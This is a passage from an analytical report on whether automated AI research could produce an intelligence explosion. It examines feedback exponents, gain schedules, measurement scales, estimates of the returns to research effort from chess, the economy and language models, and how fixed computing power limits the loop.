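| 1/(2n) | 11 | 151 | 496 | linear | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.21 | 745 | 7,418 | levels off | – |

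An AI's long-run growth is a poor guide to its early speed. An AI whose nth discovery makes it faster by a fraction 1/n never reaches a singularity, whereas one that gains a constant 10% per discovery reaches one on day 99. Yet the first AI is faster until the last few minutes before the second's singularity, because its early discoveries bring much larger gains.

A fairer comparison starts every schedule with the same gain of 10%. Adding a constant to n does this without changing the long-run shape.

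| Gains | Speed after 10 discoveries | Day of the 10th discovery | Speed on day 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.6 | 61 | infinite since day 99 |
| 10%, 9.5%, 9.1%, ... (2/(n + 19)) | 2.2 | 63 | infinite |
| 10%, 9.1%, 8.3%, ... (1/(n + 9)) | 2.0 | 65 | 7.8 |
| 10%, 8.3%, 7.1%, ... (1/(2n + 8)) | 1.8 | 67 | 3.2 |

In the model, four AIs would each have made about ten discoveries and very roughly doubled their speed after two months. Four months later, two of them would have passed every finite speed, and another would be only about three times as fast as at the start.

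### From gains to the feedback exponent

Schedules of the form g_n = c/n are Roth's model in another notation. Multiplying the factors 1 + c/n gives a speed that grows in proportion to n^c after many discoveries. Since n is the research completed so far, this is Roth's I = R^α with α = c.

The feedback exponent is therefore the same as in his model:

p = 2 − 1/c

The exponent is 2 when each discovery brings the same percentage gain, and shrinking gains lower it by 1/c. When c is 2, the exponent falls by one half and growth is still singular.

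Eth and Davidson's tipping point, at which each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, corresponds to the schedule 1/n.

Two people can thus agree that returns to AI research diminish and still disagree about whether an explosion will happen. A sceptic has to show that gains shrink faster than 1/n, so that the hundredth discovery brings less than about 1% and the thousandth less than about 0.1%. Saying that researchers find the easy improvements first doesn't show this. The rule doesn't depend on what people count as one discovery. If they split each discovery into ten smaller ones, the hundredth becomes the thousandth and brings a tenth as much, so c stays the same.

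Some schedules lie outside this family. Gains of 1/√n shrink more slowly than any c/n, with the hundredth discovery adding 10% and the ten-thousandth 1%, and growth is singular. Roth's pessimistic case, in which intelligence is the logarithm of research, has gains of roughly 1/(n log n). These gains eventually fall below every c/n, but their sum is infinite, so speed has no ceiling. Speed has a ceiling exactly when the gains have a finite sum. For example, gains of 1/n² start at 100%, 25% and 11%, but speed never exceeds 3.7 times its starting level.

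### Irregular gains

The gains from real discoveries would not shrink this smoothly. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, simulates an AI that searches a landscape of possible algorithms, where height represents intelligence. The AI moves to the highest point it can find, and a more intelligent AI can search a wider area around itself. In 9 of 14 runs, intelligence made at least one sudden jump after the first step. In one run, it rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in three steps. After that, it grew only by a small steady amount that the simulation added for growing resources.

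This is weak evidence about AI research, because the landscape came from a method for drawing artificial mountains, each setting was run only once, and niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post much. But the run illustrates how an irregular schedule could mislead someone who extrapolated from a few discoveries, since it looks explosive after three steps and finished after ten.

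Ord notes that small random deviations usually leave the type of growth unchanged, as long as they never stop progress entirely. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the relationship between capability and progress at every future level, and strong gains later can make up for weak ones now. Without a strong assumption about that relationship, no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing and how far developers can shorten each round.

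### Near the threshold

If the exponent is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 may make little difference for a long time. For example, if the idea-difficulty parameter β is 0.5 and the duplication parameter λ is 0.6, returns to research are 1.2 and p is 1.1, so each doubling of capability takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, returns are 0.8 and p is 0.9, so each doubling takes about 7% longer.

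| Doublings | Rise in capability | Months if λ is 0.6 | Months if λ is 0.5 | Months if λ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | thousandfold | 22 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | millionfold | 34 | 60 | 125 |
| 40 | trillionfold | 42 | 120 | 627 |

After a thousandfold gain, the growth rate has only doubled in the accelerating loop and halved in the slowing one. The accelerating loop reaches infinity after about 45 months, and it reaches the thousandfold gain halfway through that time.

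How much the threshold matters depends on how far capability can rise before something else stops it. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the whole rise would take about two years on one side of the threshold and three and a half on the other. If it could improve a trillionfold, the same small difference in λ would make the rise take 52 years instead of three and a half.

Researchers would also struggle to tell early on which loop was running. The second doubling takes 2.8 months in one and 3.2 in the other, a gap of less than two weeks. In a loop without duplicated work, exponents of 1.1 and 0.9 correspond to schedules of about 1.1/n and 0.9/n. The hundredth discovery then brings a gain of about 1.1% or 0.9%, and few research teams could measure the value of a single idea precisely enough to distinguish the two.

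*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same difficulty somewhat differently. It treats progress as the product of a baseline research rate, the productivity of direct work at the current frontier, and the feedback from AI to AI research. If direct work becomes less productive as the frontier advances, this damps progress, and the loop is "supercritical" when the feedback outweighs the damping. A higher baseline rate scales both effects, so it speeds everything up without changing the threshold. A subcritical system can therefore progress quickly if computing power or human effort is plentiful, while a supercritical one may at first amplify progress too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary acceleration.

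The loops in the table show how long this confusion could last. Suppose the slowing loop starts three times as fast, so that its first doubling takes one month. It then takes about 14 months to rise a thousandfold, compared with 22 for the accelerating loop. The accelerating loop catches up only after 31 months, when both have risen about 120,000-fold. Until then, anyone who judged by the level of capability alone would mistake the slowing loop for the explosive one.

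### Changing the scale

These calculations measure capability by research speed or efficiency, but much of the evidence about AI is test scores and ratings, and there is no agreed way to convert these into research speed. Ord notes that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that even those who agreed on how to rank all AI systems would still need a reason to assign them particular numbers. A ranking shows that one system is ahead of another, but not whether it is twice as intelligent.

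For some changes of scale, the effect on the exponent is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher replaces A with its mth power, B = A^m, where m is positive. If A has a feedback exponent of p, then B has an exponent of

1 + (p − 1)/m

The new exponent is always on the same side of 1 as p, so switching from a quantity to its square or square root cannot turn a rising growth rate into a falling one. But it can change whether absolute gains get larger or smaller. In Roth's model with α at 1/3, intelligence has an exponent of −1 and gains less each year. Accumulated research, which the commenter preferred to plot, is the cube of intelligence, so for the same AI its exponent is 1/3 and it gains more each year.

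Logarithms change more. If B is the natural logarithm of A, the power law becomes

dB/dt = k e^((p−1)B)

When p is 1, the right-hand side is the constant k, so exponential growth on the original scale is linear on the logarithmic scale. Doubly exponential growth, which is super-exponential, becomes exponential after taking one logarithm and linear after taking two. In one of Ord's examples, progress rises as the tenth power of time, so its curve gets steeper every year while the curve of its logarithm gets flatter.

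Thorstad argues that exponential growth in hardware brings only linear gains in performance at chess and other tasks. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold rise, or about 25 doublings.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of hardware added 50 Elo points at chess, or about 1,250 points in all. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent would have risen about 1,300-fold. Performance would then grow as the logarithm of hardware on the Elo scale, and as hardware to the power 0.42 on the odds scale. Both are slower than the growth of hardware itself, so Thorstad's claim holds in that form. But the two curves lead to very different results in Roth's model, where intelligence takes about 370 billion steps to reach 30 if it is the logarithm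 of research, and about 200 steps if it is research to the power 0.42. Neither chess scale measures how fast a system could do research, so neither shows which curve applies.

Taking the logarithm of a measure does not remove a singularity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Two similar measures either both have a singularity, on the same date, or both have none, though growth can be super-exponential in one and not in the other.

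This agreement is less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose a curve with p = 2 starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 10. Its logarithm also becomes infinite then, but it is only 2.3 at year 9 and 6.9 about four days before year 10, and it passes 50 only in the last trillionth of a second. Any real system would reach a physical limit before then, so someone who watched only the logarithm would see a modest rise and then a plateau.

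### An infinity that does no harm

Other changes of scale can remove a singularity altogether. One example is the average time between mistakes, Ord's case of a harmless infinity. Suppose an AI starts by getting every task wrong, and its percentage of correct answers rises by ten points a year. The average number of tasks per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error rate, follows exactly the p = 2 curve of the last example.

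| Year | Tasks per mistake | Logarithm of tasks per mistake | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

In year 10, the AI merely stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this with physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

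The example matters in practice because one of the most widely used measures of AI progress resembles it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long they were. Ord points out that the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from little data, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The time horizon also measures how long a task is, not how fast the AI works, so Ord doubts that a rise in it would by itself shorten the rounds of self-improvement. Even a time horizon that grew faster than exponentially would not show that p is above 1 for research.

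### Efficiency, speed and intelligence

Measuring efficiency avoids part of the problem, because doubling efficiency on fixed chips doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, a doubling about every nine months. This means that developers can get the same result with 1/700 of the computing power, not that AI has become 700 times as intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller account would include downstream capabilities and how gains depend on a system's scale.

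The size of this gap depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Ord cites a 2019 paper in which Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently, properly measured by capability per unit of input, such as data or computing power. On that definition, some gains in efficiency are gains in intelligence. If intelligence instead means the range and difficulty of the problems a system can solve at all, efficiency might become infinite while intelligence stayed finite.

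Ord explains that this could happen because much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Where no program can grade the work, even unlimited computing power might not make current systems excel. An efficiency explosion could therefore end with an AI far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This matters most for the feedback loop if the AI is weak at something research needs, such as judging which questions are worth studying. The number of AIs doing research would still rise with efficiency, but the speed of research would not keep up.

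The philosopher Chalmers (2010) had earlier treated speed and intelligence as independent in *The Singularity*, so a machine that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent. In one example that combines them, each machine spends two years of its own working time building a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years of calendar time, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years, and speed and intelligence both grow beyond any finite level.

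The doubling of speed alone makes the series end after four years, so the gains in intelligence could be much smaller without changing the date. If the intelligence gains halved each time, speed would still become infinite, but intelligence would level off 21% above the start.

Even with constant gains, speed rises about a millionfold after twenty generations, while intelligence rises less than sevenfold. Intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level only in the last microsecond of the four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process, but argues that speed and intelligence could first get close to their physical limits. If speed reached its limit after twenty generations but intelligence kept rising by 10% per generation, each generation would take a minute and intelligence would double about every seven minutes. The limit on speed would remove the singularity from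 the example without making progress slow. Progress would become slow if the gains in intelligence shrank, but Chalmers's example assumes they stay constant.

### Work and calendar time

Even with an agreed scale, "improvements get harder" can mean that they take more work or that they take more time. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two and judges an AI system by how much work it needs to reach a given result. His test for recursive self-improvement applies to a chain of systems in which each helps build the next. Each new system must need less work than its builder needed for an equally large further gain, or must gain more from the same resources. He compares each improvement with the system that produced it because a better AI may reach a fixed target more easily without finding its own next improvement any easier.

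On a fixed stock of chips, this test and the feedback exponent give the same answer, provided that "work" means computation and a "comparable" improvement means another doubling of efficiency. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, suppose that each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Each paper takes half as much computation after a doubling, so the next doubling takes three quarters as much computation as the one before. It also takes three quarters as long, because the chips run at a constant rate. Improvements are then getting harder when measured in papers but easier when measured in computation. If each doubling took three times as many papers, improvements would be getting harder by both measures.

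If a developer keeps adding chips, doublings of efficiency can come faster even as each one takes more computation. Suppose each doubling takes 20% more computation than the last, but the developer adds 50% more chips between doublings. Each doubling then takes 80% as long as the one before. The tenth takes about five times as much computation as the first, but about 87% less time. This acceleration depends on the added chips, and doublings would start to take longer as soon as the developer stopped adding them.

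Sunehag thinks AI development may be in this position. Current models help people write code and prepare training tasks, which adds to the material for training the next models. He cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion commits, or recorded changes to code, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Commits measure activity, so the increase is weak evidence of how much better the training material has become. But it shows how quickly one resource can grow, and therefore why faster AI releases would not prove that each improvement takes less work. Sunehag also expects progress in waves. A new method brings slow gains at first, then rapid ones, then few or none, until another way of organising the work begins a new wave. In the gain schedules, the count n would partly reset with each wave.

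One of Sunehag's results limits how many times an improvement of a fixed size can get easier to make. If a system needs 1,000 steps of computation to make an improvement, and each successor needs at least one step fewer for the same size of improvement, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. After that, further recursive gains must come from larger improvements or more information. The limit is far too loose to predict a date, but it rules out an infinite series in which each doubling takes three quarters as much computation as the last.

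Work also has to include people's hours. If people and machines can work fully in parallel, an improvement takes as long as the slower of the two. Suppose an improvement needs ten days of machine time and 3,000 hours from a team that supplies 100 hours a day. The team takes 30 days, so the improvement does too. A better AI then takes over most of the coding, which cuts the human work to 600 hours but doubles the machine time to 20 days. The improvement now takes 20 days, and reducing the human work further would save no time because the machines are now slower than the team.

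## What past research says about the returns to effort

Nobody has observed a fully automated research loop, so estimates of the returns to research, r, come from human research. They compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew. For AI software, most central estimates are above the tipping point of 1. But the intervals are wide, and assuming that computing power for experiments stops growing lowers the estimates by a quarter to two thirds.

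### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method of estimating r divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows 15% a year while the number of researchers grows 10% a year, r is 1.5, which means efficiency doubles one and a half times each time effort doubles.

In Jones's equation, A grows at a steady rate only when L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Then λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so dividing the growth rate of A by that of L gives λ/β, which is r.

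The shortcut of dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort fails when effort has not grown steadily. Suppose a new field has a hundred researchers, hires nobody, and makes its software 20% more efficient this year. Dividing 20% by zero gives infinite returns, even though the field may be about to run out of easy improvements. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that the shortcut works well if effort has risen continuously and λ is large, but can mislead if λ is small.

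If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so many pairs of values for λ and β fit equally well. The ratio is enough to determine whether an automated loop would accelerate, but not how quickly.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). One of its cases is the whole US economy, for which Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a different calculation, which assumes that λ is 1, and get a β of about 3.1 and therefore an r of about 0.32.

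If AI software had the same β and λ, the feedback exponent p would be −1.1. Each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before, and even the absolute gain each year would shrink.

However, falling research productivity does not by itself imply such a decline. Research productivity is the technology's rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers. If a field doubles its researchers and its technology keeps improving at the same rate, research productivity halves, whatever that rate is. With λ at 1, every field with steady progress and a growing number of researchers therefore has a β above zero. Finding r also requires knowing how much the technology improved while research productivity halved.

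Research on computer chips has had high returns. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. For graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. Both estimates may be somewhat too high. With r at 7 and λ at 1, β is about 0.14, so each doubling of performance lowers research productivity by only 9%. Ideas for better chips get harder to find, but a software loop with the same returns would still accelerate, with each doubling taking 55% as long as the last.

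The figure for the US economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the yearly data with a model that allows for random shocks. When they excluded results in which more research slows progress, they got an r of 0.25, close to the original. But their estimate of β was 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and they could not statistically reject the possibility that measured research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity had risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

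Part of the problem may be how effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues divided national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Critics had already objected that the results depend on such choices. Anyone who has other reasons to believe that research drives productivity can still accept an r of about 0.3, but the data add little support for that belief.

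### Computer chess

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, offers much better data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day to measure research effort. They converted 255 observations of the program's Elo rating into efficiency, based on how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in strength. On this conversion, about 99 Elo points equal one doubling of efficiency.

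The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. This r is significantly above 0 but not significantly below 1. In an automated loop with these values, p would be 0.92 and each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. Here the data do support a link between effort and progress (p-value 0.004), though Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that volunteers ran more tests when the program was improving quickly.

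Chess also shows that the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other can give a badly wrong r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. At the fitted value, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved much faster than that, partly because of a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

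Chess has the best data, but the results are hard to apply to an AI that improves itself. Testing an idea takes computing power as well as the thinking behind it, so the estimated returns to effort do not isolate the returns to thinking.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

For most software, researchers know only how much efficiency improved over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields and measured effort by the number of authors who had published on each subject. They started from deliberately vague assumptions, under which r was equally likely to be above or below 1 and had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. They then updated these assumptions using the one growth rate available for each field.

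| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, and efficiency in that row means how much experience the AI needs. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

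Fast progress does not imply high returns to effort. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its r is less than half as large. This is because the number of authors publishing on deep learning for vision nearly doubled every year, while the number working on SAT solvers grew by only about 9% a year. Linear programming improved slowly, but its median r is still slightly above 1 because the number of people working on it grew so little.

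The SAT result is the only one in the table whose whole interval is above 1, but it is also the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues got their growth rate by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in the abstract of a paper on SAT solvers that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The computer vision estimate matters most for the debate, because both Forethought reports start from its median of 1.4. Its interval includes 1 and covers only the uncertainty within the model. A single growth rate is not enough to test whether the model fits, and a different measure of effort would change the estimate.

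Estimates of λ are even less precise. For computer vision, the median is 1.41, but the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. The 17-month estimate by Chan and colleagues relies on a similar λ of 1.40. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more trustworthy than λ or β alone.

### Language models

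In a post published by Epoch, Ho and Whitfill extended the same method to language models by counting papers that cover both language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate of r is higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and the 90% interval lies above 1, which on its own would favour an explosion.

They then tried a more direct measure of effort, which combines the growth in OpenAI's staff and in its spending on computing power between 2022 and 2025. The growth rates below use natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

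- Staff grew at 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold.
- Computing power grew at 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold.
- The efficiency of training language models grew at 1.1 a year, or about threefold.

Ho and Whitfill assumed that staff and computing power each matter in proportion to their share of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024, so computing power's share was 59%. Counting only research staff and including their stock raises it to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill used 67%. With that weight, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

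The same researchers, studying the same technology, estimated returns above 1 when they measured effort by papers and just below 1 when they measured it by OpenAI's staff and computers. The second estimate avoids using papers as a stand-in for work, but it assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. It also attributes all the progress to OpenAI's growth, although the company uses ideas from outside.

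### How fast AI software improves

The growth of efficiency, the numerator of the fraction, is as uncertain as the growth of research effort, the denominator. The next table keeps the growth of research effort at 0.85 a year, the figure for OpenAI's staff, and changes only the growth of efficiency. The row for image recognition comes from an earlier period and is included for comparison.

| Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | Gain in a year | r |
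|---|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 0.6 |
| Training language models, slow end of Epoch's interval | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 0.7 |
| Training language models, Epoch's central estimate | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.2 |
| Language models, Eth and Davidson's compromise | 6 months | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| Training language models, fast end of Epoch's interval | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.0 |
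| Cost of running language models | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling time of just under ten months. Epoch's 95% interval for language models is 5 to 14 months, so uncertainty about this number alone leaves both outcomes possible. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for 2019 to 2026 would give an r of about 1.1.

The value of r also depends on its denominator, the growth in effort. Ho and Whitfill also say that AI companies almost double their staff each year. If effort doubles every year instead of growing 2.3-fold, the r from Epoch's central estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

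The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. For image recognition, OpenAI tracked how much computing power it took to train a system to a fixed level of performance. The amount needed fell 44-fold in seven years. By the same measure, it halved every four to six months for translation, every four months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these estimates cover shorter periods and use rougher data.

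Epoch's estimate for language models covers training from 2012 to 2023. It is probably too low as a measure of all software progress, because it leaves out improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance as much as using five times the training computation would. An estimate based on the falling cost of running a model at a given level of performance is probably too high, because that cost also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on six months as a compromise.

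Erdil and colleagues point out that a new method may save a far larger share of computing power in a large system than in a small one. Suppose a method saves nothing in a small training run but cuts the computing power needed for a very large one tenfold. A company that moves from small runs to large ones will record a tenfold efficiency gain, though much of it came from having more chips. Developers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that kind of gain by moving to larger runs.

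Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for the efficiency of language models, and they suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, an average over earlier years understates how fast efficiency has grown recently. An estimate of r based on that average is not necessarily too low, because effort may also have grown faster.

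### From past returns to an automated loop

An estimate of past returns needs several adjustments before it applies to AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson think that capability gains might double r, and that improvements made after training might double it again. As a rough check, they compare algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems rose by a median of 28% a year, with the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States, which grew by about 7% a year. That would make r about 4. They guess that r is currently between 1 and 4, before lowering the range to allow for fixed hardware.

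Davidson and Houlden reached their median estimate of 1.2 by making adjustments one at a time. One adjustment doubles the estimate to account for capability. Two kinds of evidence support this: small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5.

They made their largest reduction, from 3 to 1.7, by multiplying r by 9/16 to account for the loss of ever larger computers. The ratio comes from two estimates of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. The studies also differ in method and in the years they cover, so the ratio may reflect more than scale. Without this reduction, the median would be about 2.1.

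The two groups differ most over computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden lower r from 4 to 3 to account for computing power no longer growing. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training run for a leading model. Computing power has grown, but so has the size of those runs, so developers have never been able to run many more of these experiments. Improvements made after training also depend less on large experiments.

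Ho and Whitfill lower r by two thirds because, in their baseline model, AI researchers multiply only labour, which accounts for a third of research effort. Their OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their other estimates are also below 1 after the cut. Doubling r for capability, as Davidson and Houlden do, would raise the OpenAI estimate only to 0.64. If Davidson and Houlden had made the same two-thirds cut and kept their other steps, their median would have been about 0.5.

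The budget share is a weak basis for so large a cut. It measures the importance of computing power only if markets are competitive and companies divide their spending in the most productive way. It also reflects research with today's mix of staff and chips, which would be very different if millions of AI researchers shared the same chips.

### Measuring research effort

Counting the people or papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which lets information skip layers of a neural network. Language models rely on it, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision. A count of language papers would leave out that work, and adding every vision paper would bring in many that never helped language models.

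A narrow measure of research effort can lower the estimate of r, because narrow measures of a new field start from almost nothing and so tend to grow faster. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. They note a counterargument, that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because nobody has shown that they work in very large models.

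Headcount also doesn't account for changes in the quality of researchers. If a field expands by hiring less productive people, effective effort grows more slowly than headcount, so the true r is higher than the estimate. Spending has a similar flaw, since a sudden rise in budgets can push up salaries without buying much more research.

Progress may also cause research effort to grow. Companies hire more researchers and buy more chips when a field looks promising, so effort rises alongside progress that might have happened anyway. Economists usually handle this by finding an outside event that changed research effort and could have affected progress only through that effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event in computer chess but found no convincing one.

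### Beyond the range of past experience

Jones wrote his equation for economies where the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. An automated loop might multiply research effort a thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill think this is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the equation.

The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. It therefore predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though people and machines would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the effect of extra effort depends on how good the software already is. In this model, suddenly adding many researchers cannot immediately make the software very efficient. The model is more realistic on this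 point but harder to estimate from data.

There is also little past evidence of what happens when researchers become smarter instead of more numerous. No number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would do useful AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a model in which research effort is high only if AI is both efficient and capable. If a modest rise in intelligence makes research much faster, estimates that count only extra copies are too low. But if intelligence is what matters and has grown more slowly than efficiency, estimates of r that measure progress by efficiency are too high.

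These objections would not all move the estimate in the same direction, so they do not justify replacing an estimate near 1 with a confident value above or below 1. They are a reason not to take the 90% intervals literally, since these are valid only if the equation holds and the measure of effort is right.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the same historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would test the extent to which computing power limits software research. An organisation could give randomly chosen groups of researchers different computing budgets and compare the improvements they find.

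Such a trial would directly measure the weight of computing power in research effort, which Ho and Whitfill had to infer from OpenAI's budget. Suppose groups with ten times the computing power made only 1.5 times as much progress, and that λ is 1. The weight would then be about 0.18 instead of 0.67. In their calculation for OpenAI, this would raise r from 0.96 to about 1.2 before the allowance for fixed computing power, and from 0.32 to about 0.98 after it. The loop, which had looked certain to slow down, would then be roughly at the tipping point.

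Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn much of what they need from small runs, and a fixed stock of chips would slow them down less.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Researchers usually change both in the same paper, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. An experimenter could train old and new algorithms on old and new data and compare all four combinations. If data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion, but they would not rule one out, because AI can also filter and check data and write new training problems.

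A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that these trials were feasible. They preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over, and whether AI is getting better at learning from little data and continuing to learn after training. This research would help show when full automation might arrive, but it would not measure how much each further round of research achieves.

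Cost is the main obstacle to the experiments. Testing whether an improvement holds at the scale of the largest models requires training a model of that size, and only a few companies have enough chips to do so.

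## Whether people, experiments or computing power hold the loop back

Returns to research above 1 make the loop accelerate only if every input to research grows along with AI, or if AI can substitute for the inputs that don't. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays the same, and people may still have to do part of the work. If research cannot do without these inputs, they limit its speed however many AI researchers are available.

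Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would then increase its computing power per worker. When σ is zero, the company needs the two inputs in a fixed proportion, like buses and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

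For example, suppose research effort F depends on computing power K and labour L, with equal weights:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table keeps K at 1 and shows how far F rises when labour grows from 1.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
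| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed input caps research effort, but the cap varies enormously with σ. At 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles research effort, while at 0.9 a loop could run for a long time before the shortage of computing power stopped it.

### Tasks that only people can do

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI applies this idea to the tasks that make up AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Jones's equation adds all researchers together, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many complementary tasks, with a σ below 1.

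The numbers of human researchers and of chips that run AI researchers are fixed. The general level of AI technology, A, follows Jones's equation, with research output in place of labour. Increasing A affects research in two ways.

- **Automated share.** AI can do a larger share of the tasks. When A rises by 1%, the share that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). Tadepalli calls the automated share "capability", which is a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this literature.
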